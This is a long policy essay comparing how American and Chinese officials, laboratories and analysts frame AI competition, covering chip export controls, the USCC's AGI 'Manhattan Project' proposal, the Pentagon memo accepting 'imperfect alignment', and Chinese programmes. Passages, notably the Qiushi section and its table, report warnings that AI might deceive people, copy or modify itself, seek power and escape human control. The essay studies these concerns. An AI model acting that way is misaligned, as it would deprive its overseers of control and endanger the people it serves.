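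In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the policy to a small group of officials and advisers. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked for the NSCAI. Transformer also describes three beliefs that became popular in Washington policy circles and together make up the full advantage frame: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would seize lasting dominance.

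The first controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT, but Transformer dates key officials' growing concern about AGI to after the release. Belief in AGI may therefore better explain why chips became the centre of Biden's China policy than why officials imposed the first controls, which they could also have justified by ordinary military uses of AI.

The evidence is also indirect, since Transformer attributes these beliefs to officials without quoting them. It discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two of the research institutes it credits with shaping the policy. Just Security separately argues that the controls presumed rapid AI self-improvement might come soon, which supports Transformer's account but is also an interpretation.

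Biden's officials continued to pursue AI safety policy at home even as they tried to hold China back. In Just Security's assessment, safety had roughly equal status with economic opportunity under Biden. The administration also studied at length whether to restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify, and concluded that restrictions were premature but that the risks needed monitoring. Its domestic policy was therefore a mild form of restraint, well short of a slowdown.

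### The proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

The clearest official call to race for AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first item in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts orders for it ahead of others.

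The recommendation includes no safety condition. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which is how most people use the term, but adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Because these standards differ, Congress could not have told from the definition when the project had succeeded.

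The recommendation also does not mention self-improvement, the usual reason for expecting a small lead in AGI to become permanent. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made a historical argument instead. He told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power", as quoted in the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. That is a much weaker claim than decisive strategic advantage, because steam power and electricity shifted the balance of power without letting any country permanently dominate all the others.

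In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the race to his colleagues, said the United States should assume that China might surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China had moved ahead. This reasoning makes the proposal hard to refute, because a lack of evidence that China is racing would not count against it.

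When asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability." He added that there were risks to confront along the way. His first answer is about who should own AGI, which addresses the question only if the owner can control it. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was asked about regulation and said he worried more about complacency while China surged ahead. Neither man rejected restraint outright, but both put it off until after the project had begun.

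The commission's later work gives more attention to other routes to power. The first proposal in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a single agency to run export controls and sanctions. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper, examines how China's open models help it put AI cheaply into factories, logistics and robots, which reinforces its strength in manufacturing. The paper still describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, but it places much of that contest in factories, whereas the 2024 proposal placed it in the laboratory. A working paper does not retract the commission's earlier recommendation, and commissioners may hold both views.

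### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), the Trump administration's main AI strategy, opens by describing AI as a contest for "global dominance" that the country has already entered. The next sentence explains what winning means: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The size of an ecosystem depends on how many people and companies use and build on a country's technology. This definition of winning does not include being first to AGI, and the introduction and the passages on adoption, exports and security risks do not mention self-improving AI.

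In its AI Action Plan, the White House promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance". It blames slow adoption, especially in large organisations, more than a shortage of good models for keeping AI from its full potential. Ding has the same concern about diffusion, but the White House expresses it in the language of dominance. The growth in the plan is also less widely shared than the growth frame implies. In the foreign policy section, included in AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House offers the full range of American chips, models and software to countries that join "America's AI alliance" and seeks to deny adversaries advanced computing power.

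The White House calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and tells agencies to consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome rules. But its interest in adoption also gives it reasons to want some safeguards. It says distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk are among the causes of slow adoption in fields such as health care. It also wants research into how AI models work and how to control them, because armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

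Under the plan, the government would test whether the most advanced models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. One stated reason is that risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have, so the testing is partly a way to gather intelligence on rivals. None of the actions listed in the plan's section on testing would let officials delay the release of a dangerous model.

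The language of dominance may have weakened restraint elsewhere. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, passed on by a critic of the race narrative, but it describes the effect Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about in 2018.

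### Market share and military speed

Some officials behind Trump's AI policy doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI and one of the plan's three signatories, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The "stack" is everything needed to use AI, from chips to finished applications.

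In November 2026, METR found that one leading developer was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That makes Krishnan's "proven wrong" look premature, though it does not settle when AGI will arrive.

Like those who describe AI as economic growth, Sacks thinks its value comes from wide use, but he treats the gains as something one country wins from another. If a ministry or bank abroad builds its services on American chips and models, it will probably keep buying American upgrades and following American standards. China could win the same customers with cheaper products.

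Sacks's doubts about AGI did not make him more willing to accept regulation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he said it showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This argument about racing China does not require a belief in superintelligence, because a race for customers can make every delay seem harmful, just as a race for AGI can.

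The worry about Chinese products has since spread to the American market. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already widely use open-weight Chinese models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the foreword, the committee chairmen compare these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid billions to remove. The committee's first recommendations are about building an American alternative. Its concern with cost and dependence is much closer to Sacks's definition of winning than to the USCC's.

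The Pentagon's AI strategy puts speed of adoption above almost everything else. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the administration calls the Department of War, sent senior commanders a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). In AI research, alignment means how reliably a system pursues the goals its designers intend. Hegseth does not define the word, so by imperfect alignment he may have meant anything from unreliable answers to an AI that acts against its operators.

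To apply this judgement, he instructs that the latest models reach military users within 30 days of public release, and that buyers make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. He lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring rules, among the possible "blockers" to remove. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in law. New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, so a supplier could not forbid military uses that the law permits.

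Hegseth writes of an "AI arms race" and "Military AI Dominance", but his memorandum does not mention AGI or self-improvement. He describes the speed of learning and the rate of adoption as decisive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) likewise interprets the strategy as an attempt to force adoption across a defence establishment with many separate centres of authority.

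Adoption has been rapid. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the department's main AI platform had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. The Navy has repeated the sentence about alignment in its own strategy.

In the models discussed earlier, a country whose stake in AI is economic growth loses almost nothing by testing a system for a few months. Hegseth also cares mainly about adoption, but he considers such delays dangerous. Delay matters more to an army because it gains from a technology only relative to its enemies, while hospitals in two countries can both gain from it. A focus on adoption therefore keeps the losses from restraint small only where countries can share the benefits.

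### The technologists' case for a lead

The writers who take AGI most seriously discuss safety more than the officials who doubt AGI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to automate AI research and produce an intelligence explosion. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and, according to Transformer, called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply to beat China. He wanted a lead over China partly because it would give "room to maneuver" on safety.

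Dario Amodei made a related proposal the same year in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A group of allied democracies, an "entente", would build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the necessary chips. It would then offer other countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they accepted liberal democracy. Countries that refused would face armed forces strengthened by AI.

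Amodei's proposal treats AI first as a strategic advantage and then as a source of economic growth, because the entente would win a decisive lead before spreading the gains. The plan depends on rivals accepting these terms. A government that expects the entente to demand regime change has strong reason to resist before the lead becomes decisive, so the proposal could provoke the race that the entente is supposed to win.

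Amodei's company, Anthropic, developed the argument in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese developers catch up or come close.

Self-improvement is central to this forecast. Anthropic expects that "frontier models will help build their own successors", and because this research also needs chips, it expects an advantage in chips to grow into a lasting advantage in AI. The company still avoids the strongest version of the view that AI is a strategic advantage. It warns that the word "race" may falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects a continuing contest in which adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability also matter, though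 it ranks model capability first.

Anthropic argues that a large American lead over China would help safety in two ways. When Chinese models are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead would relieve that pressure. It would also give Washington more influence over China in safety talks, which Anthropic supports.

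The first reason agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*. But in that paper's model, hostility to the rival cancels part of the benefit of a lead, and Anthropic calls a Chinese lead one of the greatest threats to a successful transition. Anthropic also does not commit to using any of the American lead to slow development, and in its favourable scenario that lead is still growing in 2028. The lead would make restraint easier, but Anthropic does not say in its paper who would exercise it. Amodei went further in September 2026, when he called for a slowdown.

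*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rates the prospects for Chinese-American cooperation on catastrophic AI risks as "medium-low". It argues that if cooperation is unlikely, near-equality between the two countries is dangerous because it leads both to lower their standards, so the United States must pursue "decisive technical superiority". It also suggests that spreading American AI may do more for safety than limited agreements would, because it considers China's safety culture the greatest source of risk.

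The report acknowledges that safety advocates may fear a race for supremacy, but argues that the competition is already under way and that no better alternative is feasible. This argument is stronger against a plan for the United States to stop alone than against a verified agreement, because the prospects of an agreement depend partly on whether Washington seeks one.

Those who see AI as a more ordinary technology reject the idea of a decisive lead. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion article, describes AI as a continuously evolving technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". It argues that economic power goes to whoever spreads AI through industry first, and that China is probably ahead in this. China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity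 each year than all other countries combined. The article also puts the American lead in frontier models at only two or three months.

The same article supports some restraint. It proposes targeted, enforceable safety agreements, and it uses Cold War arms control treaties as a precedent rather than the Manhattan Project. It criticizes the American military for sometimes taking more than a year to certify a model, and argues that China deploys models more smoothly because it reviews them before public release. On this view, a well-designed safety check can speed up adoption. The article describes its opponents less reliably. It presents the AI Action Plan as a race for AGI, although the plan defines victory by the size of an AI ecosystem.

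### Whether to sell chips to China

The dispute over chip sales shows most clearly how strongly policy depends on what counts as winning. If the winner is whoever first builds AI that improves itself, every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival run experiments and shortens the American lead. Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls, including on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to such use by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

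If the winner is whoever supplies the world, selling chips to China helps America win, because it takes sales from Chinese competitors. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to build its own. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Export controls damage the American lead under this definition, although they protect it under the first.

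The two camps also disagree about the facts. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have only 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027, and notes that executives at leading Chinese laboratories complain of a chip shortage. The Cipher Brief's article counters that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from more than a year to a few months despite the controls. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and attributes China's progress largely to evasion through smuggling and "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It cites a smuggling case in which prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

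Sacks argues that controls push China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing began investing heavily in the industry years before the controls existed. This weakens Sacks's argument but does not refute it, since a government that already wants to make its own chips may try harder once it cannot buy foreign ones.

People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about the controls. Suppose the controls delay Chinese AI by two years but also cause China to have a competitive chip industry ten years from now. Someone who expects self-improving AI in 2028 would gladly accept that trade, because the delay covers the period they think matters. But if they expected the gains from AI to arrive over several decades, they would think a brief delay was not worth creating a permanent competitor.

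Neither position on chip sales would restrain AI development in the United States. Sales on Sacks's terms would even make a unilateral American pause harder to defend to anyone who fears Chinese developers, because they would help those developers narrow the American lead.

### What these texts can reveal about belief

Official documents are compromises, so a signature shows only that an official could accept the text. Sacks signed a plan that calls for denying adversaries advanced computing power, although he favoured having Chinese AI run on American chips. The plan does not mention AGI, and that omission is just as hard to interpret. The plan directs intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects and funds research into controlling AI. Someone might write that whether they privately expected superintelligence or thought of AI as useful software with some military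 risks.

Positions also tend to match commercial interests. Nvidia profits from selling chips abroad, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays, and according to Transformer it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund is better evidence than the essays that he believes his forecast, but it also gives him a reason to want others to believe it. It would profit from a boom in data centres whether or not AGI followed.

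Readers learn more from a text when its writer makes a claim that could prove wrong or admits something inconvenient. Anthropic has said that it expects transformative AI by 2028, which readers will be able to check. Hegseth mentioned alignment in a memorandum about speed, though he had no need to. This suggests that someone in his department had considered the risk and decided to accept it, but the memorandum does not estimate how large they thought it was.

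## How Chinese officials and technologists describe AI

Many Western specialists hold that Beijing sees AI as a tool for growth and is not racing to AGI. American policy depends a good deal on whether they are right, because the argument for racing requires a rival that is racing or soon will be, and American officials nearly always have China in mind.

The claim fits the Chinese government's AI programmes, which concentrate on adoption, but not several of China's leading AI companies, which say they want AGI. The government also competes hard over industries and chips, so it would be wrong to take the claim to mean that Beijing is not competing.

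### Programmes for adoption

Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors, and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026). His main evidence is China's national programmes. The "AI Plus" (AI+) Initiative aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, mentions general AI only cautiously but makes "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, a major priority.

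In April 2025 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* reports that the official headline called for an "application-oriented approach". It concludes that China's aim in the AI race is to embed AI throughout its economy as quickly as possible.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks Americans and Chinese leaders interpret news about AI differently. In interviews that Thompson (2026) collected in *How China Thinks About AI*, he said that whenever there is a safety incident or AI solves a mathematics problem, Americans ask whether AGI is close. He said China's political leaders do not start from that question. If he is right, evidence that AI is speeding up its own development may alarm officials in Washington, while officials in Beijing may see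 it as a sign that the tool is getting better.

The growth frame also dominates Xi Jinping's speeches on AI to foreign audiences. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he compared AI to a horse that must run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's (新华社) commentary on the speech, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), explained that development needs speed but rests on steadiness, and that a horse without reins may run wild. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and said China would bring its AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. Many countries can share these gains, although they also win China customers and allies, much as the White House hopes to win them by exporting American chips and models.

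Spending supports Chan's view more strongly than speeches do. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on computing power and a race to AGI. A government determined to win that race would presumably try to close the gap. But China may be spending less because it does not want such a race, or because it cannot get the chips.

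### Rivalry within the growth frame

Chan cites the government's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan as another programme for spreading AI through the economy. The plan also aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal goes beyond keeping up with other countries, though it does not mean the government expects lasting dominance.

Chinese writers often call AI a "commanding height" (制高点), a military term for ground from which an army can control what lies below. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou (周力, 2026) wrote that all major countries see AI as a key field for seizing the commanding heights of future development. He compared the rankings of Chinese and American models and concluded that the gap was still narrowing. Later in the article, he called AI first of all a tool that humans made and a force for raising productivity. Because he applied the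 military term to "development", even his most combative phrase belongs partly to the growth frame, and it does not imply that the first country to get ahead will permanently keep others from catching up.

The government's most intense effort is in chips. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build a largely self-sufficient supply chain, and notes that the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41%. The USCC asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI, while Beijing's equivalent is for chips, which China would need whether it wanted AGI or cheaper factory robots.

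R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, argued in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that American talk of a race is largely a justification that officials add to policies afterwards. In China, he said, the race is "more baked into the dynamic", because competition is a political and economic imperative. On the same podcast, Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously without making AGI the goal, and compared its approach to AI with its earlier approach to computers and the internet.

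Chinese policy can be intensely competitive and still aim for something like David Sacks's idea of winning, in which the world uses a country's technology. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence.

The growth frame may justify less restraint than the formal models suggest. In those models, a growth-minded country gives up little by holding back. But a government that has already had its chip supply cut off by a rival may reasonably fear that falling behind will leave it dependent on suppliers who can cut it off again, even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

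### What Chinese laboratories want

The people building China's most advanced models talk about AGI much more than the government does in its programmes. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading developers, both say AGI is their goal. He considers himself an outlier among analysts for taking such statements so seriously. A leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI.

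Chinese developers are also open about pursuing self-improving AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that they were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

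These companies want AGI, but they may not see it as a strategic advantage, since a founder can want to build AGI without believing that the first country to have it will dominate the others. The LessWrong post gives its author's impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which he suspects influences how they think about risk. The argument for dominance, and much of the argument that AI could be catastrophic, begins with the step from AGI to superintelligence.

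Commercial motives also complicate the evidence. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it was aiming for superintelligence. Sheehan said in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Another analyst in the story called Alibaba's commercial strategy and its public views on superintelligence "symbiotic". Alibaba profits if customers expect to need much more computing power, whether or not superintelligence arrives.

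Chinese researchers may also picture AGI differently from Americans. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to imagine human-level intelligence emerging slowly, as machines learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. If AGI has to learn in factories and on roads, whoever is ahead cannot gain a large lead through a few months of computing, so a decisive advantage is harder to obtain.

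This makes China's spending on robots difficult to interpret. Chan counts it as evidence that Beijing is interested in applications. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that China is pursuing embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. A robot on a car assembly line can both build cars and supply data for training a general intelligence, so spending on robots does not distinguish between the two motives.

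The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four views of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This summarizes the evidence better than the unqualified claim that China is not racing, which fits the 2025 plans more closely than the laboratories' 2026 statements.

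Chorzempa also said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment and security. Laboratories that expect this have little reason to do much safety research of their own. The plan works only if American companies publish their methods and the methods work on other models. His account also suggests that the Chinese laboratories' pace depends partly on the Americans, since there is less to follow when the leader slows down.

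### What Chinese experts have said about extreme risk

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) tries to compare what experts in the two countries have said about the worst dangers of AI, using public statements by officials, senior academics and company experts. For China, Wasil and Durgin first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, and used the results to find further search terms, including the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to people at institutions that regularly advise the government. Durgin translated statements that had no English translation. They searched for American statements in a similar way, concentrating on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

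Experts in both China and the United States have voiced concern about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that if AI reached an intelligence explosion, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI with nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. In the United States, Dario Amodei told the Senate that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole.

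Some Chinese scientists went on to ask for strict limits. Zhang and Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The 2023 statement recommended immediately shutting down any system that crossed certain red lines. It also recommended that developers of the most advanced models be required to show regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross those lines.

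The differences between the countries were mostly political. China's national cybersecurity standards committee told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves. The same document lists inciting people to overthrow the socialist system among the main security risks of AI content. A Chinese official who calls for "safe and controllable" AI may be thinking of political speech, a machine that resists shutdown, or both. Chinese statements also put more emphasis on equal access to AI for all countries, while American ones focused on standards and cooperation with allies.

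Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic. Their collection shows that influential Chinese people could express these fears in public by 2024, but not how many share them. A similar search would find agreement between almost any two countries with worried scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* still gives a reason to take the statements seriously: Chinese policy does not all come from Xi, and debates among intellectuals help to inspire and shape it.

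### The warning in Qiushi

These scientists' vocabulary has since spread to more authoritative texts. Wasil and Durgin quote the first text in the table below. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, describes the next three.

| Date | Text or speaker | Warning or principle |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | National standards committee | Companies must treat with caution any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. |
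| September 2024 | Safety framework issued under the cyberspace regulator | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. |
| September 2025 | Expanded framework | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first. "Preventing loss of control" becomes a principle. |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control". |
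| November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and AI might threaten human survival. |

The 16 November issue of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes their abilities hard to predict with the usual tests. The essay describes deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the danger that military AI will speed up a conflict. Qing Yuan calls it more alarming that frontier models show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even endanger human survival.

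The earlier frameworks placed loss of control in the future, whereas Qing Yuan writes that the signs are already visible. An expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website had already mentioned the danger to human survival, but according to the LessWrong post, Sheehan says Qing Yuan's essay contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Eleven days later, on 27 November, a shorter article on Qiushi's website (求是网), *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the warning word for word, which suggests that no one important had objected to it.

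The warning is a small part of a long essay, much of which presents AI as a source of economic growth. Qing Yuan calls AI a general-purpose technology that can improve itself, combining two ideas that Americans usually set against each other in debates. Qing Yuan also complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital in the industry, and that most developing countries are missing out.

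Qing Yuan calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, along with safety red lines. The essay does not specify the red lines or propose slowing AI development. It asks governments to give industry reasonable room to experiment and to make full use of AI's value to the real economy. Internationally, it calls for support for poorer countries and a larger role for the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. It objects to export controls and to countries that put their own security above that of others.

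Qing Yuan takes extinction seriously but proposes an odd order for international cooperation. Because rivalry makes broad agreement difficult, Qing Yuan would begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Governments would then work together on the most dangerous risk only near the end. Trust may have to grow this way, but anyone who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years probably wouldn't choose such a slow route.

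Analysts differ over how much official weight to give the essay. The LessWrong post notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The essay's main practical effect may be to strengthen Beijing's existing argument that, if AI can threaten everyone, no single country or club of allies should write the rules, and China must help write them. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS) openly describes this as a contest of narratives. In its account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling the danger, while China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

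Chinese warnings about AI can be sincere even when they serve the country's diplomacy. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the same centre, draws on 14 rounds of unofficial talks with American experts since 2019. Xiao Qian writes that many experts on both sides privately share similar worries, and that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if each side treats every advance as the other's loss. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. He is less optimistic about military AI and considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

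### Rules for products without a ceiling on capability

In some respects, China regulates AI products more strictly than the United States does, and its officials plan to go further. The standards committee told companies to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which say that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and that users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions.

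A general AI law may follow. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was accelerating research into legislation. On 3 November the national planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. "Whole life cycle" could include training as well as use, so the standards might one day apply to systems still in development. The existing rules, as The Straits Times describes them, cover how a system behaves and who can stop it, but do not limit how capable it may become.

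The growth frame explains this combination fairly well. Rules that make products reliable help hospitals and banks adopt them, which is what Xinhua means when it calls steadiness the foundation of development. Product rules also let the Party control what chatbots tell people, which it would want even if AI posed no danger to humanity. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI will help people tear society apart.

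A ceiling on capability offers few of these benefits. It would give up future gains of unknown size in every sector. Because China is behind, a ceiling is even less attractive to it. If both countries stopped where they are and Washington kept its chip controls, China would be accepting second place. A common ceiling at the American level would let China catch up, but Beijing would have to believe that American laboratories had stopped. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing instead sees American calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

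The *Qiushi* warning is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. With the invented growth-frame numbers used earlier, a mutual halt becomes worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 1.4%. Leaders who held the growth frame and took the essay's warning at face value should therefore at least be interested in a halt. Either they think the risk is much smaller than the wording suggests, or they doubt that the United States would comply, or they expect more from advanced AI than steady growth.

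Some Chinese experts would accept a limit narrower than a general ceiling on AI. Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, which carries the motto "better slow than sorry", reprints an interview with one expert from the state newspaper China Daily. The expert described AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses, but said superintelligence would be more like a living being, whose thoughts people might not understand and could not easily control. Someone who makes this distinction can support nearly everything in the AI+ Initiative and still oppose superintelligence. Qing Yuan's red lines could also be drawn between AGI and superintelligence, if officials ever defined them.

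### Problems in reading Chinese statements

Censorship makes public agreement weaker evidence of what people in China believe. An official who thought the country should race to superintelligence could not easily contradict the Party's emphasis on applications in public, so the absence of such voices shows less than it would in Washington, where officials openly disagree about what winning means. Some departures from the Party's usual message are more informative because of censorship. A sentence about human extinction in *Qiushi* must at least have been acceptable to its editors, who are not free to print whatever they like. Liang's leaked remarks are useful because he did not mean them for the public, although he was speaking to investors, who may have wanted to hear about AGI.

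Diplomacy affects the content and timing of statements. Qing Yuan's essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and a warning about shared dangers suited the occasion. But the essay ran in a Chinese-language theory journal intended mainly for Party officials. If the leadership had only wanted to reassure foreigners, an English statement from the foreign ministry would have worked better.

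Translation can exaggerate how much the two countries agree. 通用人工智能 literally means roughly "general-purpose AI". An official who promotes it may only want versatile models, while a founder who uses the same term may want a machine that equals human experts. The city of Beijing's measures to promote 通用人工智能 offered the usual support for computing power, data and applications, and did not describe a transformed society. The ambiguity also affects Wasil and Durgin's study, because its first search term could bring up texts about ordinary AI. Their later terms, such as "existential risk", are less ambiguous.

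The key phrase in the *Qiushi* essay, 智能爆发, is also ambiguous. Some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", a period of rapid progress, rather than the self-reinforcing "intelligence explosion" discussed in English. The weaker translation changes the essay's meaning less than it might seem to, because Qing Yuan also writes about self-evolving agents and AI with goals that humans did not expect.

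The hardest problem is the chip shortage, which could lead Beijing to describe AI as economic growth even if no one there preferred that view. Chan says that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency largely out of necessity. Qian argues that each country sees the future of AI through what it already has, which for China means factories and for the United States means chips. A government that cannot win a race for computing power has good reason to say that the race is about something else. US chip controls, which rest partly on the fear that China will race to AGI, may therefore have helped produce the policy that analysts now cite as evidence that China is not racing.

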